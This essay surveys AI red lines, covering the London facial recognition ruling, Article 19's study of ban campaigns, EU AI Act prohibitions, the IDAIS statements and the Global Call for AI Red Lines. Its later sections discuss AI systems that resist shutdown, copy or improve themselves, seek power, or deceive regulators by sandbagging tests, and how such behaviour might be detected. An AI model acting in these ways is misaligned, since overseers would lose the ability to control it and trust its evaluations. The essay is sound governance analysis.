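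**Is it lawful?** In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its rules did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use live facial recognition. London's Metropolitan Police adopted a more detailed policy in September 2024. It allows the technology in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. The legal scholar William Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the police divide London into hexagons, score each one on three years of crime data, and count those in the top quarter for their area as crime hotspots.

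Two people challenged the policy. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, was passing London Bridge in February 2024 when the system matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, had begun to avoid protests where the police used the cameras. On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed their claim, finding that the policy limited officers' discretion clearly enough.

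The High Court did not decide whether it was necessary, because the claimants had not raised the point. The police would have to show that ordinary inquiries or a more targeted search would not work. This depends heavily on the facts, and would be easier to show for an armed suspect heading to a particular station than for a routine operation on a shopping street.

**Is it proportionate?** A court would have to weigh the arrests and rescues the cameras enable against the scanning of everyone else, the wrongful stops and the deterrent effect on protest. The London policy requires officers to make this assessment before each deployment, which the judges considered a real safeguard. The assessment may soon matter more, because in September 2026 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called on police chiefs to use facial recognition at protests. Big Brother Watch condemned the proposal as an attack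 on lawful protesters' anonymity.

The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality either, or argue that the technology was unlawful in principle. Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, nevertheless said the court had been clear that "our use of Live Facial Recognition is lawful", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. His statement is broader than the ruling. As Page points out, the judges also left open whether the policy could cover permanent cameras, and the claimants barely developed their argument about racial discrimination.

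Thompson has said he intends to appeal. Campaigners have also kept up pressure outside the courts. In August, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and seven other organisations asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its planned use of the technology (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*).

The argument for a total ban therefore depends on the claim that scanning a crowd of people who are not suspected of anything is disproportionate, whatever the police are looking for. The High Court did not examine that claim.

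### Article 19's three grounds for a ban

Article 19 (2024) studied how rights groups argue for AI red lines, through expert meetings and interviews with organisations in several countries. It focused on police use of facial recognition and on the United States, where campaigners had won most of the bans. Most of its sources were campaigners, so the study is better evidence of their arguments and tactics than of whether bans reduce harm.

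It found that campaigners give three main reasons for a ban:

- **Risks to rights that no safeguard can remove.** Campaigners say that facial recognition in public threatens privacy, assembly and equality, and that wrongful arrests threaten liberty. They make a similar argument about emotion recognition, software that claims to read people's feelings from their faces, because it intrudes on their private mental life.
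- **Worsened imbalances of power.** Governments and companies gain new means of controlling people, often without public debate. In countries from the UK to India, civil society groups have learned of deployments only afterwards or from newspapers.
- **Inaccuracy.** Studies have found racial and gender bias in commercial facial recognition. Emotion recognition has a more basic problem, because it relies on a widely discredited theory that facial expressions reveal inner feelings in the same way everywhere.

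The human rights ground fits the legal test most closely. An imbalance of power is harder to challenge in court because no treaty gives people a right to as much power as their employer or government. But considering power imbalances draws attention to settings that the debate tends to neglect, such as workplaces. Article 19 notes that people discuss biometric monitoring at work mostly in terms of privacy or effectiveness, although intrusive technologies often become normal in workplaces before the state adopts them.

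### Where campaigners had won bans

San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in May 2019. Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California followed within weeks, and Boston, Portland and several other cities did so later. Article 19 gives civil society much of the credit for these bans, and believes the San Francisco ban helped bring about the later ones.

The bans differed in important details. Portland's covers donated technology as well as purchases, which closes a common loophole, since companies sometimes give police forces their products for free. Boston's bars the city from letting a third party run face surveillance on its behalf. But officials there may still use evidence from another body's system when they investigate a specific crime, as long as they did not ask for it.

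Some of these victories did not last. New Orleans allowed its police to use facial recognition again in 2022, citing rising violence. The American Civil Liberties Union's Louisiana branch reported that supporters of the change admitted they had no evidence it would help. Virginia replaced a near-total ban on local police use with a list of permitted uses. California's three-year moratorium on biometric surveillance through police body cameras expired in January 2023.

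In 2020 Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition product for a year, and Microsoft and IBM also announced limits. Article 19 is wary of such commitments because companies can reverse them quickly and these appeared to apply only in the United States.

Courts and regulators restricted particular systems. In Brazil, a court stopped a São Paulo metro operator from using cameras to record passengers' reactions to advertisements without their consent. In the UK, the data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, a company that collects photographs of faces from the internet. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, but a higher tribunal later reversed that decision. The dispute had reached the Court of Appeal by October 2026, when Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company argued its technology does not monitor anyone's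 behaviour. Several years of litigation still had not settled whether the regulator could act against one company, which helps to explain why campaigners prefer legislation.

### Advice on strategy

Several bans and moratoriums came after authorities had begun using the technology and people had suffered harm. Article 19 therefore advises campaigners to demand public notice before a government adopts an AI system, including one received as a gift or on trial. It also recommends building coalitions beyond digital rights groups and questioning whether the technology would solve the problem its sellers describe.

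Campaigners also have to decide whether to ask for a ban. One of them told Article 19 that demanding a ban can be "the end of the conversation" with a government that has already decided to use a system. A moratorium may keep the discussion open and leave time to gather evidence, but it can also expire with nothing to replace it, as California's did.

Campaigners face a similar compromise when they choose the scope of a proposed ban. A narrow demand, such as no facial recognition by city police, is easier to explain and win, but border agencies and private companies may keep using the technology. A general principle would also cover future technologies, if someone has the authority to decide what falls under it. Companies may also respond to a ban in one country by selling to countries with weaker laws, so Article 19 wants bans to cover exports.

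The London case seems to bear out Article 19's warning that a court challenge can end with judges confirming that existing law is sufficient. Page thinks the High Court's ruling has strengthened the argument for wider use of facial recognition while the government is preparing new legislation. The claim was narrow, which may have made it seem safer to bring, but its failure gave the police a victory on a question that mattered less to campaigners than necessity did.

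### Do red lines create new obligations?

Article 19 treats a red line as something campaigners have to win, most clearly from a legislature. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line*, published in July 2026 before a UN meeting on AI in Geneva, argues that states have already accepted a duty under human rights law to restrict any practice that nobody can show to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that red lines merely apply this duty to AI.

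The organisation reserves red lines for harms inherent in a system's purpose, rather than harms that better design or oversight could reduce. Its candidates are biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities.

Human rights treaties bind states, and companies' enforceable duties come mostly from national law. Global Partners Digital therefore overstates the law when it describes human rights law as binding on both states and companies. Its argument is still a good one to use with diplomats, because a government finds it awkward to reject a duty it already has.

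The London ruling is a bigger difficulty for the claim that existing human rights law already forbids live facial recognition. Judges applied that law and allowed the practice to continue, so a general ban would impose a new restriction on the police there. Global Partners Digital could reply that the court never considered necessity or proportionality. But until a court does, the claim is a prediction about how judges would rule. A red line in legislation would settle the matter without a separate lawsuit over each deployment.

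### The termination obligation

The 2018 Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence require an institution to terminate any AI system that people can no longer control. More than 150 experts and 40 organisations had endorsed the 12 principles by their launch in Brussels, according to EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* (2018).

In its explanatory notes, The Public Voice calls this obligation the "ultimate statement of accountability". The reasoning is that institutions must answer for what their systems decide, and they cannot do so for a system they do not control. The argument does not depend on an estimate of how many people an uncontrolled system might kill, and it applies to a welfare agency's software as much as to an advanced AI agent.

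According to the notes, the ban on general-purpose government scores is a check on power, because competition and regulation might restrain a private company's scoring system but nothing comparable would restrain a government's.

Marc Rotenberg, who helped draft the guidelines, later linked them to the wider campaign for red lines. The abstract of his lecture in IEEE's *AI and the Global Call for Red Lines* (2025) presents the new initiative as building on the termination obligation. He and Randolph also argue that an AI impact assessment has real consequences only if "no go" is a possible result, as it is for environmental assessments.

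The obligation is a flawed safeguard against catastrophe because it takes effect only after control is lost. A welfare agency can still shut down software that its staff no longer understand, but an institution may be unable to comply if its system resists shutdown or has copied itself elsewhere. To prevent this, the obligation would have to take effect earlier, for example when a system fails a shutdown test.

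### What the 2021 coalition asked of the EU

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Article 5 of the draft listed four kinds of prohibited practice: manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring and live biometric identification by police. On 30 November 2021, 114 civil society organisations issued *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, which called for wider prohibitions and several new ones. The table compares their main requests with Article 5 of the Act as adopted in 2024.

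| Practice | What the coalition wanted | What Article 5 did in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A ban without any need to prove harm | Bans it only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Protection for every sensitive characteristic, including health and migration status | Covers age, disability and social or economic situation, and requires significant harm |
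| Social scoring | A ban that also covers private companies, without conditions such as "trustworthiness" or "over a certain period of time" | Covers companies and drops "trustworthiness", but keeps the condition about time |
| Remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public | A ban for all users, both live and on recordings, with no exceptions | Bans only live use for law enforcement, with three exceptions |
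| Emotion recognition | A general ban | Bans it in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by biometric data | A ban in public places, and everywhere for protected characteristics | Bans inferring certain traits, such as race, religion or sexual orientation, with an exemption for some police work |
| Predicting crime | A ban on all such use by police and criminal justice authorities | Bans predictions about individuals that rely solely on profiling or personality traits |
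| Profiling migrants | A ban where it restricts the right to seek asylum or makes procedures unfair | No specific ban |

The final law has eight prohibitions. The coalition had not requested one of them, a ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. The academic chapter *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says organisations such as EDRi and Access Now played an important part in protecting fundamental rights during the legislative process.

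Article 19 is more critical, describing the Act as a case where even mature, coordinated advocacy failed to produce red lines. That seems too harsh, given the bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work. Still, campaigners had come close to winning much more. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a total ban on live biometric identification in public, but the ban did not survive final negotiations with the member states.

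Article 19 blames lobbying by technology companies and start-ups for the weaker text. Governments' own interests seem to have mattered at least as much, since the table shows that the coalition did best on bans that would restrict companies and employers and worst on those that would restrict police forces and border agencies.

### Adding new prohibitions

The coalition also worried that the list of banned uses would become outdated. The draft let the Commission add some new uses to the high-risk list but not to the banned list. The coalition wanted written criteria for unacceptable risk and the same updating procedure for both lists.

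The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to review the Act's bans every year but gives it no power to change them. The Commission missed the first deadline, in August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published that May, notes that only new legislation can change Article 5, which lists the bans. The Act sets no explicit criteria for new bans, so the Commission inferred two conditions from the law's purpose. A practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under an existing prohibition, and other EU laws must not fully cover it.

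The second condition makes the Commission's test narrower than the one rights groups use, because a practice can violate rights and still not qualify for a new ban. One member state suggested a ban on AI systems for creating or spreading harmful software, but the Commission thought other laws probably covered the risk. Most member states at the relevant meeting in May 2025 saw no need for change. They pointed out that the bans had applied only since that February and that the rules on enforcing them would not apply until 2 August 2026.

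Yet the EU added two prohibitions within weeks of the Commission's report. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had supported the ban on sexual deepfakes because existing law mainly dealt with the spread of such images on platforms, not their creation. The prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

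A provider breaks the new rules if it markets a system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Developing the underlying ability to generate images remains legal, so this rule is weaker than the capability ban that experts in London proposed.

The lawmakers also applied the human rights test to their own bans. They acknowledged that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but defended them as lawful and proportionate. This is partly why the rule on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. Human rights law can therefore limit the scope of a red line as well as justify it.

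The speed of the change somewhat weakens the coalition's case for a special updating procedure. Lawmakers added the new bans to a bill and adopted it less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. But sexual deepfakes had caused a public outcry, and banning a practice that harms a less visible group might take much longer. Article 19 warns that governments could also use an easier procedure to remove hard-won prohibitions.

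### Exceptions for police and national security

A participant in one of Article 19's meetings warned that exceptions "can swallow any rule". The Act's ban on live biometric identification shows how this could happen. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. In each case the cameras have to scan everyone present, even to find one missing child. The Act also does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

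Defenders of the law can point to its safeguards. The exceptions apply only in member states that pass legislation allowing them. A judge or independent authority must find each use necessary and proportionate before it begins, although in an emergency the police may start first and must then request approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. These conditions are stricter than those in London, where senior police officers authorise deployments.

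The safeguards preserve some of the ban's effect, but a prohibition that allows a use whenever an authority finds it necessary and proportionate returns to the case-by-case test that a red line was supposed to replace. Police forces also need to have the cameras and software ready for the permitted searches, which makes it easier to widen the exceptions later.

Article 19 would put the burden of proof on whoever wants an exception. A government would have to show that a ban would damage public safety and that no less intrusive method would work. This would rule out vague exemptions for "public safety", but it would not satisfy someone who believes that scanning crowds is always wrong. To support a ban without exceptions, campaigners would have to accept that the police will sometimes fail to find someone the cameras could have found. Few of them say this so directly, and it is the part of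 their case that voters are least likely to accept.

### Arguments that depend on accuracy

Campaigners often begin with errors because errors have identifiable victims, such as Thompson. Misidentification is still a problem. In November 2026, the body that inspects UK police forces examined retrospective facial recognition, in which officers search for a face from an existing image. According to Big Brother Watch, the inspectors found that the software was more likely to misidentify people from ethnic minorities and that some officers treated a probable match as certain.

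However, a ban justified by the software's errors loses that justification as the software improves. In a hypothetical case, a camera scans 100,000 people to find one suspect. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, about ten innocent people may face questioning. If it wrongly flags only 1 in a million, it will usually flag no innocent people, but it will still scan 99,999 people whom the police had no reason to examine.

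Most rights groups know that objections based on accuracy weaken as the technology improves. More than 170 organisations warned in an open letter, quoted by Article 19, that making scanning technologies more accurate would only "perfect them as instruments of surveillance". Their better argument is against the scanning itself, and it applies whatever the error rate. Evidence about accuracy can still support a moratorium.

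Emotion recognition is a partial exception. If facial expressions do not reliably reveal feelings, more data or computing power will not enable a system to identify emotions reliably from faces. But a future system might infer emotions from better evidence, such as several bodily signals at once. Campaigners would then have to rely on the argument about mental privacy.

The choice of argument also affects how firm a line campaigners defend. Big Brother Watch signed the 2021 statement calling for a ban on remote biometric identification from recordings as well as live images. In the group's later response to the police inspectors, its legal officer said there "may be a place for retrospective facial recognition" with limits like those on DNA and fingerprints. This response asks for regulation instead of a ban, though the two positions may concern somewhat different uses.

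### Where the two traditions disagree

Under human rights law, a practice can be unacceptable because of what it does to each person, even if few people are affected and they later recover. Groups that instead choose red lines by severity and irreversibility would give low priority to several practices that the EU has banned. For example, using AI to read employees' emotions will not cause a global disaster, and an employer can stop doing it.

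Red lines based on human rights law also leave out some dangers. Article 5 does not mention self-replicating AI or help with biological weapons, and the 2021 coalition did not ask for bans on them. A human rights claim usually needs an identifiable person whose rights an authority or company has restricted. A small chance of a pandemic endangers everyone, but before one happens no one in particular can show an injury. A state's duty under human rights law to protect life could in principle support limits on AI systems that pose such risks. But the proportionality test developed as a way to judge measures that governments take against people, and it gives little guidance on how much risk from a new technology is too much.

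The traditions agree most closely on mass surveillance and manipulation. Zeng and colleagues would forbid AI from helping to surveil or manipulate whole populations without their consent, because such systems could trigger a catastrophe. Rights groups object even if no catastrophe follows. This difference matters when someone proposes a safeguard. Secure systems and reliable shutdown controls might satisfy a person worried about a catastrophe, but they would not protect a protester whom the cameras had correctly identified.

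## Scientists' statements and open letters

Scientists and campaigners also propose AI red lines in joint public statements. They can invite a small group to negotiate the wording, which helps them agree on specific prohibitions. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) negotiated a text this way in Beijing in March 2024. Organizers can instead write a text and seek as many signatures as possible, which is easier if the text avoids details that would put people off. The Global Call for AI Red Lines began collecting signatures in 2025.

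### The IDAIS meeting in Beijing

IDAIS first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. It met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, as the research organisation FAR.AI describes in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Safe AI Forum, then a FAR.AI project, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted the second meeting. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Governance specialists such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto also took part.

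On the first day, the participants discussed safety research and possible forms of regulation, which led to a joint statement. Some of the wording of its five prohibitions is loose, perhaps because the participants had only a day to settle it. On the second day, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. FAR.AI reports that the officials were enthusiastic, but it helped run the meeting, so its account is not independent, and the officials' enthusiasm does not commit their government to any action.

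According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed the statement, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, and UK government officials. Campaigners still cite it largely because Chinese and Western experts agreed on it. But the hosts convened the meeting to discuss extreme risks, so the signatories were not a representative sample of AI researchers.

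### The five red lines, word by word

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed these prohibitions as the start of a longer list:

1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
2. **Power seeking.** No AI system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence".
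3. **Assisting weapon development.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
4. **Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. **Deception.** No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

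The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system from having the ability to do these things, so it can cross them without ever using that ability, while the red line on power seeking forbids only actions.

Replication is the easiest to test. Evaluators can put a system in a closed network, give it no help, and see whether it produces a working copy. "Improve" is harder to test because the signatories did not specify how much improvement counts. An AI agent that rewrites its own instructions after a mistake has arguably improved itself.

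The phrase "approval and assistance" requires humans to help with the work as well as authorise it. If an AI system designs a successor alone and an employee merely approves it, the system has still crossed the red line. Proposals that require only authorisation would allow this. However, nobody has defined how much assistance is enough.

People may also disagree about whether systems have already crossed this line. One commenter on the Global Call's online announcement, *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, cited a paper titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, but thought that systems at the time could not yet replicate at full scale on the internet. The Beijing wording does not require replication at that scale, so an unaided copy in a laboratory would be enough to cross the line.

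The red line on **power seeking** depends on what "unduly" means. A company that connects an AI agent to its payroll system increases the agent's power, and nobody would object in principle. Evaluators could count how often an agent tries to obtain passwords, money or computing power that its task does not require. That count would leave out influence over people, such as a chatbot's influence on millions who follow its advice. How much influence is undue is a political judgement that cannot be made by testing.

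The **weapon development** red line depends on the word "substantially", but the statement gives no figure for how much uplift is too much. It refers only to "actors", without distinguishing novices from state laboratories. It mentions designing weapons, although a group that already has a design may need more help with production. Read literally, it would also stop nuclear-armed states from using AI to design their own warheads, which they would be unlikely to accept. The reference to the two conventions is firmer, but those treaties bind states, and someone would have to decide what it means for an AI system to violate one.

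**Cyberattacks** are the only item with a natural unit of measurement, since a regulator could replace "serious financial losses" with a sum of money. But the loss depends on the victim as much as on the attacker. The same break-in might cost a shop one day's sales and a bank many millions. Evaluators also cannot cause real losses in a test, so they would probably use a proxy, such as whether a system can break into a well-defended practice network without help. The word "autonomously" might exclude an attack in which a criminal makes a few of the decisions.

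The **deception** line covers only what designers and regulators believe about the other four, so a chatbot that lies to customers does not cross it. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* summarises it as a ban on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. A system that crosses this line will look safe, so ordinary tests are little use. One team could train a model to hide a dangerous ability and see how often a second team finds it, which would define "consistently" as a detection rate. But a team that can find an ability a model was trained to hide may still miss one that a model has learned to hide by itself.

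None of the five red lines specifies a threshold for deciding whether a system has crossed it. The signatories seem to have known this, because they asked for methods to make the lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. At least for self-improvement, that work was unfinished in the second half of 2026. Krystal Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, was still asking how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development.

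### Testing and the developer's duty

The Beijing signatories wanted developers to prove compliance. To support this, they proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that they would know about the most advanced AI within their borders and could restrict it. Regulators in each country would adopt similar requirements. Access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that a country's rules met the common standard.

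The threat of losing access to markets gives reluctant governments a reason to take part. But it would work only if the largest economies were willing to exclude one another's products, and the United States and China would be hard to exclude because both are large markets and the main sources of advanced AI.

To keep testing up to date, the signatories recommended more red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and automated evaluations under human oversight. They also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A government could check this spending more easily than compliance with any of the five red lines, if it defined what counts as safety research.

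### What the later dialogues added

IDAIS met in Venice for three days in September 2024. The sessions covered early warning thresholds, verification and international governance, according to AIR, an AI institute at Tsinghua University. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to prepare for AI emergencies, fund independent research on verification and adopt a "Safety Assurance Framework".

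Under this framework, developers would have to show their national authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. The earlier statement put the burden of proof on developers without specifying who would judge the proof. The new wording also covers systems that a company builds but never releases. The signatories, whose text appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, also proposed an international body that could later set verification standards and use them to check how each country applies the framework.

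Futurism thought the Venice statement covered what to do in some detail but was "relatively vague" about the risks. The reference to the Beijing list partly answers this criticism, but it also means the framework includes the list's undefined terms, such as "unduly" and "substantially". National authorities would have to define these terms before they could judge anyone's proof, and their definitions might differ.

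The next dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, it focused on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Hinton and Yao attended again.

### The Global Call

On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call at a meeting in New York to mark the UN's 80th anniversary. In its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the campaign named CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI as its organisers. Another 20 organisations were partners.

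The Global Call for AI Red Lines warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen risks such as engineered pandemics, disinformation and mass unemployment. It says that some AI systems have already behaved deceptively and are gaining more autonomy. The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign suggested that governments could do this through a UN resolution or a joint declaration by ministers. It chose an early deadline because it feared that delay would leave governments less able to intervene.

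The request for enforcement reflects a weakness in one of the campaign's own precedents, the Biological Weapons Convention. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the convention had no verification measures and that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. The organisers replied that they knew this history and had mentioned enforcement and verification because of it.

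The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* counted more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as signatories at its launch. By 30 July 2026, its website listed more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations. Counts of the most prominent signatories vary because sources group them differently. The press release reported nine "former heads of state or ministers", while Transformer counted two former heads of state. The press release listed ten Nobel laureates, while the website's later figure of 15 combines Nobel and Turing Award winners.

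Several senior employees of AI companies signed, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who later proposed limits based on perplexity. Transformer noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

### The Global Call's examples

The text itself contains no specific red lines. The campaign puts its examples in the questions and answers on its website, with a note that these may not reflect every signatory's views. In July 2026 there were six examples of red lines on uses:

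- letting AI decide on nuclear launches or other critical nuclear commands
- weapons that kill people without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- systems that pass themselves off as human
- generating child sexual abuse material, and hidden or manipulative interactions with children
- manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion

The four examples of red lines on behaviours concerned cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that people cannot shut down. At the launch, the two lists had eight examples in total. The organisers have since added the examples on children and persuasion and expanded the one on cyberattacks, so the earliest signatories signed a call with different examples.

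Three of the examples cover the same ground as the Beijing statement, with different wording.

| Subject | IDAIS in Beijing, March 2024 | Global Call website, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication and improvement | No ability to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | No development or deployment of systems able to replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation |
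| Weapons of mass destruction | No substantial increase in anyone's ability to design them | No deployment of systems that facilitate their development |
| Cyberattacks | No ability to carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously | No uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |

These differences would matter in a treaty, and a person could reasonably support one version of each line and oppose the other. On self-replication, the Global Call requires only authorisation, which leaves a loophole that the Beijing wording closes. On weapons, the campaign leaves out "substantially", so a model that gave even slight help could break the rule. On cyberattacks, the Global Call is more permissive than IDAIS, because it would let a developer build a dangerous hacking agent and give it to selected customers if the release was controlled.

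The example on shutdown forbids anyone to develop a system that people could not immediately terminate if they lost control of it. This improves on the termination obligation in the 2018 Universal Guidelines, because the duty begins while people still have control. One commenter on the announcement objected that the rule might outlaw harmless industrial control systems designed to run without stopping. Another answered that operators can nearly always switch such systems off, if necessary by cutting the power. That seems right for most existing software, though "immediately" would still need a definition for systems that run a power grid or a hospital, where a sudden stop could kill people.

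### Two deliberate omissions

The organisers chose not to endorse any specific red line. They expected scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions together and doubted that they could write good ones themselves. Even the core team disagreed about the wording. One organiser thought that some versions would do more harm than good, and that including a specific red line in the text would probably have ruined the project.

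They also left out the word "extinction" because, as an organiser explained in the comments on the announcement, it would have prevented most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. Instead, they wrote about losing "meaningful human control", which they saw as a step towards most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early conversations with signatories had suggested that policymakers found this idea more concrete.

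The Beijing signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" near the start of their statement. They were 24 experts who had come to discuss extreme risks. A coalition that included former presidents, trade specialists and human rights advocates apparently could not agree on that phrase. Its organisers were probably right to focus on keeping control over AI systems instead, because governments can legislate for that and people can support it without agreeing on how likely extinction is.

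A commenter also asked why the examples did not include superintelligence, which might get around narrower bans. The organisers answered that the red line on self-improvement was meant to stop the systems that would lead to superintelligence.

### Was breadth bought with vagueness?

The decision not to name any lines attracted stronger criticism. One critic, in an online exchange with an organiser, compared the call to a petition for AI to be governed well, which nearly everyone could sign. The critic invented some deliberately bad red lines, including a ban on any AI system that threatens the jobs of much of the population, and could find no clear difference between these and the campaign's own examples. The critic also feared that signatories would come into conflict later, when they discovered that they had endorsed different things.

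The organiser replied that the call was more specific. It asks for an international agreement, prohibitions rather than just testing, enforcement, and action by a fixed date, and it names the risks governments should prevent. The public call was a first step, and the team had already begun holding workshops to choose specific lines. The organiser also thought the press coverage was valuable even if no policy followed.

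The example about jobs is awkward for the campaign because its text includes mass unemployment among the risks, so a supporter of the invented ban could fairly argue that the call covers it. The organisers' standard of "universally unacceptable risks" would exclude many bad proposals, but only after people had agreed on which risks meet it, and most of the dispute is about which ones do.

Still, campaigners often demand a treaty before anyone has drafted it, and a badly worded red line with 300 famous signatories might have been difficult to correct. The vagueness would matter less if the campaign used the signatures only to show support for negotiations, since they cannot show support for any of the ten examples.

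### Narrower and stronger texts

Other campaigners have tried to gather broad support for a specific demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a statement against superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories wanted to prohibit its development until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, also signed. A short text with a definite demand can therefore attract a very mixed group, although this one asks for a moratorium, which is easier to accept than a permanent ban.

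A statement on a narrow subject can still be imprecise. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates and other experts met at the Vatican in July 2026 and called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. A government that already uses AI in its nuclear forces could sign such a treaty and maintain that its own integration was careful.

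**The Pro-Human AI Declaration** combines the two designs. A coalition wrote it at several workshops, met in New Orleans to ratify it, and published it for wider endorsement on 4 March 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute press release *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Early endorsers included Bannon, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, trade unions and religious groups.

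*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles, and a few of them are red lines. One forbids designing AI systems that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Another rules out legal personhood for AI. The declaration also repeats the institute's demand for a moratorium on superintelligence, which would end only with both scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The design rule is clearer than anything in the text of the Global Call, but it appears beside aspirations such as sharing the benefits of AI broadly, so it is hard to know which principle attracted a given signatory.

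**The statement on recursive self-improvement** came from two of the Global Call's organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, with AI Safety Connect, which runs events on AI safety for diplomats and researchers. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain describes recursive self-improvement as asking an AI system to create a better one, then asking that "child" to create its own, and so on. Each generation might revise the definition of "better", so later systems could differ greatly from the original.

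On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate a slowdown, and his rivals Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly supported him. Two days later, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, wrote to governments and companies to demand urgent action, as The Straits Times' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* reported.

On 24 September, CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely" (*Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). They objected that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and said governments should use those limits as a starting point for a common threshold that independent experts verify. They also called for an authority that can enforce the rules, auditors who choose what to test and may publish their findings, and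 prompt public reporting of serious incidents.

This request is much more specific than the Global Call because it names the activity to limit and who should check. It still leaves governments to set the threshold, and "limit" could mean slowing the activity or stopping it. The condition about safety also makes it a moratorium. A government that took up the request would have to decide how much human involvement keeps AI development permissible, a question the Beijing signatories also left open.

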